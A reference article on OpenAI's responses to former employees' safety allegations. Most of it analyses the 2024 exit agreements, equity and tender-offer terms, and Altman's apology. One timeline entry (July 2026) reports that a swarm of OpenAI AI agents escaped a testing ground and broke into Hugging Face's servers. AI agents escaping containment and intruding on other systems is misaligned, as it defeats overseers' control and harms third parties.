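# OpenAI's responses to former employees' safety allegations

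## The allegations and the tests an answer has to pass

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in 2022. It started in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary, which the non-profit's board still controlled in spring 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The company is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's term for a program that can do anything a human can. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding his reinstatement, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and he was back within days.

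Six months later, a different set of complaints became public, from former employees who thought OpenAI was careless about the dangers of its technology. The company rewrote contracts, apologised, pointed to a hotline, set up a board committee and issued rebuttals. The order matters, so here are the main events.

- April 2024: OpenAI introduces the Integrity Line, its anonymous reporting hotline, by the date that OpenAI gives on its policy page. News breaks that it has fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigns.
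- 17 May 2024: Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team (OpenAI's group for controlling AI much smarter than people), explains his resignation in posts that Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI closes the team. Vox reveals the agreement that departing staff had to sign.
- 18 May 2024: Altman apologises on X for the policy that tied equity to silence, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported.
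- 22 May 2024: Vox publishes leaked company documents which, Gizmodo noted, carry the signatures of Altman and other senior executives.
- 23 May 2024: OpenAI releases "a majority" of past employees from their promises not to criticise it, in the words of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).
- 28 May 2024: The board forms a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) named Altman as one of the four directors leading it.
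- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former AI company staff publish the Right to Warn letter.
- July 2024: Whistleblowers complain about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator.
- 16 September 2024: OpenAI turns the committee into an independent oversight body of the board under Zico Kolter, a change it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman leaves the committee, as Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported.
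- October 2024: OpenAI publishes its whistleblowing rules, the OpenAI Raising Concerns Policy.
- 11 April 2025: Twelve former employees file a friend-of-the-court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's non-profit mission, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- June 2025: Two non-profit watchdogs release "The OpenAI Files", a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts that Nolan (2025) described.
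- January 2026: A revised Raising Concerns Policy from OpenAI treats AI safety concerns separately from ordinary misconduct.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that a swarm of its AI agents escaped a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they publish a letter of protest, and OpenAI defends its decision.
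- 31 October 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats have asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists.

### Five kinds of allegation

Press coverage tends to group the complaints together, but they call for different remedies. A company can quickly cancel a bad contract, but it can't go back and give last year's model another month of testing before release.

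The charge that OpenAI gagged its departing staff became public with the Vox story. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, had seen an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Kokotajlo refused to sign it. He told The New York Times that his refusal put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, the vast majority of what he owned (republished in the Star-Advertiser as *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance*). In July 2024 the SEC complainants extended the charge to cover reports to the government. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, citing The Washington Post, reports their claim that the agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators, and made them waive their right to federal whistleblower awards.

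Leike was the main source for the claim that OpenAI gave its safety research too little computing power. He complained in May 2024 that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly promised it a large share. Fortune (2024) reported within a week that the company had not kept that promise. Around the same time, Transformer counted eight people with known safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company had fired two of the eight and Transformer quoted only Leike and Kokotajlo as saying that they left because of safety.

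Rushed testing is the hardest allegation to check. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February 2024, objected to an attitude of releasing products and fixing them afterwards, which is a general criticism of the company's culture. Kokotajlo described a specific event. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft did so without approval from the two companies' joint "deployment safety board". Microsoft's spokesman denied at the time that the tests used any OpenAI model. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but it gave a year, a country and a product, so somebody with access to the records could settle it. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* repeats a further claim from The Washington Post, that OpenAI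 hurried out its newest model in 2024.

Other complaints were that employees had no one they could trust with their concerns. Kokotajlo said that the deployment safety board, after learning of the India tests, did nothing to stop a wider release. Transformer cited a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Altman's firing gave employees no confidential way to pass on what they knew. The Right to Warn letter argued more generally that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that in-house governance can't overcome them. In a declaration added to the April 2025 court brief, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about his knowledge of company practices. Markov's employer competes with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but that has no bearing on whether he remembers a staff meeting correctly.

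Finally, former staff said that OpenAI punishes people who dissent. Aschenbrenner disputed the reason for his dismissal in April 2024. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his account that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 made a similar complaint. The company rejected it, saying in a statement quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". This kind of allegation is hard to test because outsiders see a firing whether the company is punishing a critic or a real leak. The reasons would differ, but the employer holds most of the evidence about them.

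### The legal terms

Technology companies often pay staff partly in equity, a share of the company's value. The equity usually *vests*, meaning that employees earn it gradually over years of work. Vested equity is the part already earned, which OpenAI's papers call "Vested Units". Threatening to cancel it is therefore closer to asking for past wages back than to threatening to withhold a bonus. In 2024, OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so holders generally needed a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges, to turn their equity into cash.

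A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, while a confidentiality agreement is a promise not to reveal its private information. People often confuse the two, and the difference matters for nearly everything OpenAI did later. Suppose a former researcher reads in a newspaper that OpenAI released a model early and posts that this was reckless. She has broken a non-disparagement clause but not her confidentiality agreement, because she revealed nothing private. If she instead publishes an unreleased model's test results without criticising the company, she has broken the confidentiality agreement but may well have kept the non-disparagement clause. OpenAI's exit agreement was a general release, in which the leaver gives up legal claims against the company, and it included a non-disparagement clause. If OpenAI drops that clause, the leaver can express opinions about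 the company but still can't reveal the confidential evidence behind them.

Protected disclosures are the main way around both promises. These are reports, usually to a government body, that the law forbids anyone to punish. OpenAI's policy page mentions the SEC, the National Labor Relations Board, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the California Attorney General's Office as agencies that staff may approach. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it covers any adverse action against someone for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or a block on selling shares.

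The Right to Warn signers thought this protection was limited for concerns about AI, since whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worry them break no law. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, was more hopeful. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he pointed out that about 45 states, including California, recognise "public policy" exceptions that can cover a report to the authorities even where nobody broke the law. He thought a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify, but that is a prediction, and an employee who depends on their salary might want more certainty. Kohn was also discussing only reports to authorities, while the signers wanted to be able to tell the public as a last resort.

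### What the Right to Warn letter asked for

The fullest statement of what former employees wanted is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter dated 4 June 2024 (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, though The New York Times wrote of nine OpenAI insiders. The four current employees all signed anonymously. Of the seven former employees, two signed anonymously and five gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

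No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and Kokotajlo said the reason was fear of retaliation. This fits the complaint about retaliation but doesn't prove it, because people can fear a punishment that would never have come.

The signers called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
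2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise these concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

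The fourth principle is the most demanding because it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality, but the signers moderated it with a condition. They accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they want employees to remain free to go public. This gives a company a reason to build a channel employees trust, since it would then hear about problems before the press does.

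OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reported. This only partly meets the second principle. The signers had asked for a process that also reaches regulators and an independent body, with anonymity that users can verify rather than take on trust. Altman was also still on the safety committee at the time.

### Five tests for a response

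The four principles aren't enough to judge everything. They set out what one group of critics wanted in June 2024, they don't cover computing power or testing schedules, and a company could reject one of them for defensible reasons. The five tests below are this reference's own, not a court's or regulator's. A reader who weighs them differently may reach a different verdict on the same facts.

1. Does the response answer the claim the critics made? It doesn't have to concede anything, because a denial with evidence is a perfectly good answer. Microsoft's reply about the India tests was at least the right type: it was specific enough that somebody could prove it wrong. OpenAI's spokeswoman, responding to the same article, said that the company was "proud of our track record". No fact about any test could contradict that.
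2. Does it bind the company? The thing to ask is what happens if OpenAI changes its mind. AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in AI companies, warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies typically keep the right to dismiss staff at will, so a policy against retaliation may be sincere and still give a dismissed employee little to take to court.
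3. Does it reach the people it concerns? A release from a contract helps only those whom it covers and who hear about it. A hotline for employees may be useless to someone who left last month. When Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released "a majority" of past employees, somebody has to ask about the rest.
4. Can an outsider check it? Published rules, signed documents, named decision-makers and independent reviews all help. A company's assurance that it looked into a matter and found nothing wrong does not, at least not by itself.
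5. Does it last? Promises are cheapest in the week of the scandal. This test takes time, and for most of OpenAI's responses there are now about two years of later conduct to look at.

An invented case shows how an answer can pass some of the tests and fail another. A technician leaves a drug company and says that her managers shipped a batch of insulin without the required stability test. The company opens a hotline run by an outside law firm. It writes the hotline into every employment contract, informs all current and former staff, publishes yearly figures on the calls, and keeps the line open for ten years. This response does very well on binding, reach, checking and durability, but it fails on the claim she made because the company still hasn't said whether anyone tested the insulin. The company could instead have published the laboratory record for that batch, which would have answered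 her claim without promising anything about the next batch.

A company may have good reasons, such as privacy, not to publish the details of a dismissal, and even the Right to Warn signers accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. If a response fails the outside-checking test, outsiders can't tell who is right, so the failure alone doesn't show that the critics are.

AIWI cites research which found that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that raising a concern inside the company may increase the risk of retaliation. It may, but this figure isn't enough to show that. If nearly everyone tells a manager before telling a regulator, internal reporters will make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting is safer. To compare the risks, you would also need to know how many people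 reported each way and suffered no retaliation.

### Why motive is not one of the tests

A single response from OpenAI can be both sincere and public relations. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the uproar over its exit agreements, and doing so presumably helped its image. When AIWI argued that AI companies should publish these policies, it said that companies kept theirs private, with OpenAI the exception. Even if OpenAI only wanted to look good, publishing the policy let outsiders read it, and AIWI found gaps in it.

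The release of former employees from their non-disparagement clauses can also be judged without knowing whether OpenAI's regret was sincere. NBC Los Angeles, carrying a CNBC report, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as being "incredibly sorry" that the company was only now changing its language. The regret may have been real, or the lawyers and the press office may have run out of alternatives. Either way, a former employee whose clause is gone can criticise OpenAI. An executive can also apologise sincerely and leave the contract unchanged.

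The best reason to care about motive is that it seems to help predict what a company will do next, since one that acts only because of press coverage has less reason to continue once the coverage stops. Outsiders can't see motives, but they can see whether a committee still meets, whether a policy has become weaker, and what happened to the next person who raised a concern.

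## Undoing the exit agreements

The complaint that OpenAI gagged staff is the easiest of the complaints against it to assess, because the contracts leaked. Vox obtained hundreds of pages of termination papers and published the most important ones in May 2024. Outsiders can read the terms departing employees faced and see which ones OpenAI withdrew.

### How the old terms worked

OpenAI gave departing employees with vested equity a general release and demanded that they sign it. Companies often pay departing employees something extra to sign a release, such as a few months' salary. A contract generally needs "consideration", meaning that each side gives the other something of value, and Vox found that OpenAI's consideration was letting people keep Vested Units they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity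 was "egregious and unusual".

Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that employees could lose their equity for refusing to sign the agreement or for breaking it after they signed. The ban on criticism lasted for life, so someone who signed and then criticized the company ten years later could in principle still lose any equity she hadn't sold.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May 2024, quotes some of the other clauses. Signers accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement. They also promised not to "interfere" with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. The post describes this promise as a ban on nearly anything that could hurt OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought it only banned stealing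 business relationships, and the post now notes his objection.

Piper reported that the agreement also barred former staff from even acknowledging that it existed. Outsiders could take former staff's lack of criticism of OpenAI as a good sign, and the former staff couldn't correct them. Many current employees didn't know what they would have to sign when they left.

Some reports give the deadline for signing as a week and others as 60 days. Both figures come from the Vox documents. OpenAI's separation letter required departing employees to sign a release "within 60 days" to keep their equity units, and the incorporation papers of the holding company that manages the equity set the same limit. But the release OpenAI sent expired after seven days in two cases that Vox reviewed. One employee asked for another week and was told that the company needed a signature within seven days. Another asked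 for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

On paper, a leaver who missed the first week still had 53 days to sign, though she would have needed OpenAI to give her something to sign. Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, concluded from the documents that OpenAI always extended the deadline when somebody challenged it, which only helped people who guessed that they could. Mowshowitz also spoke to someone who drafts such agreements for a living and wanted to defend OpenAI's practice as mostly standard. Even this person thought seven days was highly unusual and unacceptable, and said 21 days was more typical.

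After one former employee declined the first version and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. Instead of warning that it could cancel his units, it wrote that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". If he could never sell his units in a tender offer, they would have been worth little to him for years. OpenAI could exclude someone from these sales and still truthfully say, as Altman did in his apology, that it had never clawed back anyone's vested equity.

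OpenAI had a lot of control over these sales. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million, while current employees could sell $10 million. Former employees usually had to wait months longer to sell. Those who had joined competitors were excluded from the tender and had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said the law requires it to share certain information with everyone in a tender, which in the past had included details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. It is reasonable to keep such details from a competitor's employees, but that reason is unrelated to whether someone signed a non-disparagement clause.

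OpenAI could also buy back a former employee's units at any time for their "Fair Market Value". Former employees said they had to report each grant's fair market value to the tax authorities as $0, and some asked the company whether they could lose their stock without being paid. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled vested equity or required a repurchase at $0. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion about repurchases. OpenAI was unusual in combining that discretion with a lifelong ban on criticism.

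### What a full repair required

Given those terms, OpenAI had to do five things to undo the damage:

- Cancel the threat, so that nobody loses vested equity for refusing to sign or for speaking.
- Release the people who had already signed, including from the promise to keep the agreement secret.
- Tell each of them individually.
- Take the clause out of the standard papers for future leavers.
- Secure access to tender offers. Otherwise the company could punish critics by blocking their sales instead of cancelling their units.

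### The memo of 23 May 2024

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May and shared the message with current ones. It said that it had not cancelled any vested equity ("Vested Units") and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement", so people who had refused to sign were also covered. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork.

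OpenAI promised people who had signed that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms or their non-solicitation terms, which typically stop former employees from recruiting ex-colleagues or taking away clients. Recipients compared their e-mails in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* and found that the wording varied. Somebody who had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was only a non-profit and gave no equity, got an e-mail "releasing" them from both clauses. Others were told that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because the clause stays in the contract and OpenAI could change its mind.

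A former employee who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also noticed that the original agreement could only be changed in a document signed by both parties, but OpenAI had only sent an e-mail. Mowshowitz also questioned whether the memo was binding, since OpenAI had received nothing in return for it and the person who wrote it may not have had the authority to make such a promise.

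These are weaknesses, but probably small ones. The METR employee had legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable anyway. A judge would presumably be unsympathetic if OpenAI sued a former employee for speaking after telling former staff in writing that they could.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that on 31 July 2024 the company promised senators it wouldn't enforce the non-disparagement terms. Altman went further the next day in a post on X, quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). He wrote that the company had "voided" the terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity. If the terms are void, OpenAI can't enforce them, but a post on X isn't a signed amendment.

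*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people may have signed exit agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. The post concluded that OpenAI probably hadn't written to everyone. One commenter, the employee from 2017, offered a different explanation for the silence. They had wanted to announce their release but realised that OpenAI had lifted only the ban on criticism, not the ban on mentioning the agreement. They asked human resources for permission to talk about it and got it. Other people may have received the same e-mail and not thought to ask.

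Piper said in the discussion that she was confident the release was widespread. About half a dozen former employees she had already spoken to all later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed it. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and failed to get the e-mail, apart from people with mutual clauses. People who signed before 2019 didn't reliably get one, but OpenAI reliably released them if they wrote to human resources. Her evidence is better than the count of public announcements because she had talked to the people concerned, and most people don't publicly announce a letter from a former employer's HR department.

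### Who stayed bound

OpenAI's one stated exception was that it kept mutual non-disparagement clauses in force, meaning those in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. This exception is the most likely reason Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees rather than all of them. Bloomberg didn't explicitly explain the wording, but it reported the exception in the same article. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out prominent safety researchers and would still get a good headline. Piper's conversations count against this, because the people she talked to had nothing in common that would have let OpenAI single them out for release.

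In its statement, OpenAI did not name the people who remained bound. Piper said they included Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who had just left, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Hilton similarly guessed that they were the group that originally left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

If they are right, the exception covered very few people, but those few were among the best informed. Sutskever had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman and co-led the Superalignment team.

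The exception for mutual clauses has some justification, because a mutual clause protects both sides and OpenAI can't cancel the former employee's protection on its own. But OpenAI could have released these former employees from their obligations while keeping its own promise, or offered to drop both sides' obligations, and it announced neither.

### Kokotajlo, who refused, and Hilton, who signed

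Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 without signing. Piper reported in May that he had had to surrender his equity, while OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's. Both accounts could be true, because he left expecting to lose his equity, but OpenAI may have withdrawn the threat before it was due to take effect. If the 60 days ran from his departure, they would have ended between 31 May and 29 June, and the memo went out on 23 May.

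Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees* noted that it was unclear whether someone who had refused to sign would get their equity back. The memo's wording covers Kokotajlo, since it applied whether or not a person had signed. He would still have needed a tender offer to turn the units into cash. He also remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so refusing the exit agreement preserved only his freedom to criticise.

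Mowshowitz credits Kokotajlo as the first person to refuse to sign, which would explain why the terms stayed hidden for so long. That may be a slight overstatement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who were not bound, either because they hadn't signed or because OpenAI hadn't offered them the agreement.

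The release worked most clearly for Jacob Hilton. He had signed an exit agreement, OpenAI told him he was released, and less than two weeks after the memo he signed the Right to Warn letter. He thought enforcing one of these agreements would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so their main effect had always been on how constrained people felt. That effect may have been strong for some people, while others may never have noticed the clause. Hilton still held a financial interest in the company, and he warned of some remaining legal ambiguity and "additional avenues for retaliation", though he was optimistic that OpenAI would resolve them.

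### Access to tender offers

OpenAI's memo had left out the most obvious of those avenues, the tender offer. Vox had asked whether the company would use tender offers against former staff. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". Mowshowitz objected that this was very different from "regardless of what they have signed".

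On 10 June, OpenAI gave CNBC a fuller version that included "what they signed at departure". This covered agreements already signed, at least for people the company considered "eligible". One former employee had written to OpenAI in late May to ask under what circumstances, if any, it would exclude anyone from tender events. He told CNBC he hadn't yet received a response.

Later that month, OpenAI circulated a document with new rules, which CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described on 24 June. Current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former staff working for competitors could take part in sales on the same terms as other former staff. OpenAI also promised to stop enforcing the mandatory buy-back at fair market value. The one advantage current staff kept was priority when people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. OpenAI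 made this substantial concession about a month before any senator asked for one.

The US Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), which five senators led by Brian Schatz signed on 22 July, asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provisions that it could use to penalise employees who publicly raise concerns, such as the ability to prevent employees from selling equity in tender offers. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, had told staff it wouldn't, and had updated its documents to match. The reply did not address the right to sell equity or promise that nobody would lose access to a sale for criticising the company. The omission is strange because the June document would have been a decent answer, though it may have been the result of careless drafting.

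Another stock sale followed in December. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share, Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. Roughly 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million. Their eligible stock came to $2 billion, so as much as $400 million could go unsold, and former staff would bear any shortfall. OpenAI guaranteed them only $2 million each. Even with the new equal limit, a former employee with a lot of equity could therefore be held to $2 million, the same amount as under the old unequal limit.

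But people at competitors could now sell. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria. The main condition was that sellers had received their units more than two years earlier, and Goldman reported no condition about exit agreements or criticism. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had largely settled the matter in practice, but not by contract. The incorporation papers that Vox published gave the company absolute discretion over who takes part in a tender offer, and the June changes, as CNBC reported them, did not remove that discretion.

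### What one leaver risks

Suppose an engineer named Ines leaves OpenAI in early April 2024 with $1 million of vested equity, all from 2021 grants. She wants to post, based only on newspaper reports, that OpenAI is too careless to be trusted with AGI.

If she has signed the exit agreement, the post could cost her the whole $1 million. OpenAI could also claim damages from her, and she couldn't explain to anyone why she had been quiet until then. If she refuses to sign, she can post what she likes, but her units lapse after 60 days. A good lawyer might get her the later version of the threat, under which she keeps her $1 million in units but can't sell them.

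By 24 May her position is much better. OpenAI has promised in writing not to cancel her units or enforce the ban on criticism. But it could still leave her out of the next tender offer, or buy back her units at a price that might be very low. She may think this is unlikely, but if she puts the chance of losing $1 million at 3%, her expected loss from posting is $30,000. Plenty of people would stay quiet, since she gains nothing from the post except having said what she thinks.

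By December even this risk has mostly gone. OpenAI has said it won't force a buy-back, and Ines can sell all her equity in the SoftBank deal because the $2 million guarantee for former staff is twice what she owns. Once she sells, she will have no equity for OpenAI to threaten.

She still couldn't publish the confidential test results she saw at work. If she had been senior enough to negotiate a mutual clause, the memo would also have left her ban on criticism in place.

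### The five tests

OpenAI's response is strongest in addressing the complaint itself. Former employees objected to a ban on criticism and a threat to their equity, and six days after the first Vox story the company had withdrawn both for nearly everyone. Former staff still had other reasons to stay quiet. The METR employee thought that confidentiality agreements and informal pressure, such as labs being less keen to collaborate with a critic, discouraged criticism more than the non-disparagement clause did. But those are separate issues from the exit agreement, which was the complaint OpenAI had to answer in May 2024.

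The e-mail is less effective at binding the company. A short amendment signed by both sides would have ended the argument about whether an e-mail can change the contract, and OpenAI could have written a right to join tender offers into the holding company's documents. Former staff instead got a promise not to enforce the old terms, which gives them substantial protection, but less than a contract would.

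Most of the former employees concerned received the release. Some who left in the early years had to ask for it, and those with mutual clauses didn't get it.

Outsiders can check a fair amount, mostly because of leaks. Bloomberg and CNBC saw the memo, CNBC saw the new tender rules, and several recipients quoted their e-mails online. Outsiders can only estimate how many people are still under mutual clauses.

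The signs so far suggest that the change has lasted. In 2024 OpenAI told staff that only active employees would probably be able to donate equity to charity in future. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that former staff could take part too, after a delay of about 18 months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covers a more recent case, that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Under the terms of early 2024, a post like his could have put that equity at risk. His case is weak evidence, though, because he was leaving a different company and criticising the whole industry.

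## Checking the chief executive's apology against the documents

Repairing the exit agreement didn't explain how a threat to vested equity had got into OpenAI's papers. Altman gave his explanation on 18 May 2024, the day after Vox's first story, in a post on X that Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity* reproduced. He admitted that the old exit papers had provided for cancelling equity and wrote that no company document should ever have contained such a thing. He added "this is on me", as IT Brew (2024) quoted him. Alongside the regret he made four claims of fact:

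- OpenAI had never clawed back (taken back) anyone's vested equity, and it wouldn't do so if people refused to sign.
- He did not know "this was happening", and he should have.
- The team had already spent about a month fixing the standard exit paperwork.
- Any former employee who was worried about an old agreement could contact him, "and we'll fix that too".

Vox left out the last two when it quoted the post, but Lokmat Times included them. They are also worth checking because they concern when the company noticed the problem and what it did next.

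### The equity that OpenAI never took

The first claim has held up best. Vox was very critical of Altman but accepted that OpenAI could truthfully make this claim. The company later repeated it to CNBC and to US senators, which would have been risky if it were false, because a single former employee with a cancellation notice could have disproved it.

The chief executive's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity is less reassuring than it sounds. Vox reported that most departing employees gave in and signed the exit agreement, and OpenAI had no reason to cancel the equity of people who had signed and kept quiet. The threat of losing equity could keep former employees from criticizing the company even if OpenAI never carried it out.

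Altman partly conceded this when he wrote that OpenAI had never used the provision but that it still shouldn't have existed. He did not mention OpenAI's other threat, to exclude people from tender offers if they didn't sign.

### What Altman and his executives signed

Vox published the key documents on 22 May, four days after the apology. Three of them matter most here.

| Document | Who signed it | What it provided |
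|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leavers had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units |
| Exit agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Leavers accepted a lifelong ban on criticism in return for equity they had already earned |
| Incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity | Altman, on 10 April 2023 | Leavers who didn't sign a release within 60 days lost their vested equity; OpenAI could also cut the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero |

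All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation papers were Altman's. He signed them about thirteen months before he wrote in his apology that he did not know.

Altman's signature on the documents doesn't show that he knew about the equity clause, though Gizmodo took them as a sign that he did. Chief executives sign many papers that lawyers draft, and a clause about equity is easy to miss if nobody points it out. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019. If the lawyers copied it from older papers, it would have attracted less attention in 2023 than a new clause. Altman could also have read it and forgotten it, in which case his denial was wrong but not a lie.

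There are also good reasons to doubt him. Equity was often most of what OpenAI staff expected to earn, so the rules for taking it away were important. The papers contained several such rules, and he would have had to miss all of them. Vox found it hard to understand how the executive team could have signed these documents without realising what was going on. The fact that four executives signed is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four may have relied on the same lawyers, in which case a single failure would explain all four signatures.

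The case against Kwon looks stronger than the case against Altman. The separation letter stated the threat in one plain sentence, and a letter is much harder to sign without reading than a set of incorporation papers. The human resources department may have automatically added his signature to a standard letter, but OpenAI didn't offer that explanation to Vox.

Whatever the executives knew, the OpenAI staff who handled departures knew the rule and thought of it as normal policy, so the company can't claim it was unaware. When one departing employee asked for more time, an OpenAI representative replied that the risk to equity was "true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book".

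Altman's denial is also ambiguous. "This" could refer to the clause itself or to staff using it to pressure people. He wrote it straight after discussing the provision, so Vox took him to mean the clause. If he meant the pressure, the incorporation papers don't contradict him, because they cover what OpenAI was allowed to do, not what human resources told people. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into those papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon replied that the company was sorry for the distress and was working to fix the problem, which didn't answer the question.

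### A month of repairs

Altman's third claim has some support from Kwon. In a message to employees that was leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and that the long delay before then "is on me". His timing matches Altman's, but this is weak confirmation, because the two OpenAI executives were describing the same events within days of each other and could easily have agreed on the account first. A dated draft of the new paperwork from April would have been much better evidence.

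It is also unclear what the team caught. The staff who handled exits were citing the rule to departing employees, so the team can't have just discovered that it existed. Perhaps a lawyer or a senior executive finally recognised it as a problem. Kokotajlo resigned without signing at around that time, and his refusal may have drawn their attention, but that is a guess.

A month was a long time to leave the threat in place. Redrafting a set of contracts could reasonably take that long, but OpenAI could have suspended the threat with a single e-mail to former staff. The team may well have started in April, but outsiders saw no repair until 22 May, five days after Vox's first story, when OpenAI announced changes to its departure process. The company told the people affected only after the press had made the matter public.

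The third claim also complicates the second. If the repairs began in mid-April, Altman may have heard about them then. He could still truthfully write in May that he "did not know", in the past tense, but he would have known for a month while former employees still believed they could lose their equity for criticizing the company. Alternatively, his staff may have spent a month rewriting the company's exit contracts without telling him. That would clear him of hiding anything, though it suggests they thought the matter too small for the chief executive. The date he found out would have shown which happened, but he didn't give it.

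### The offer to get in touch

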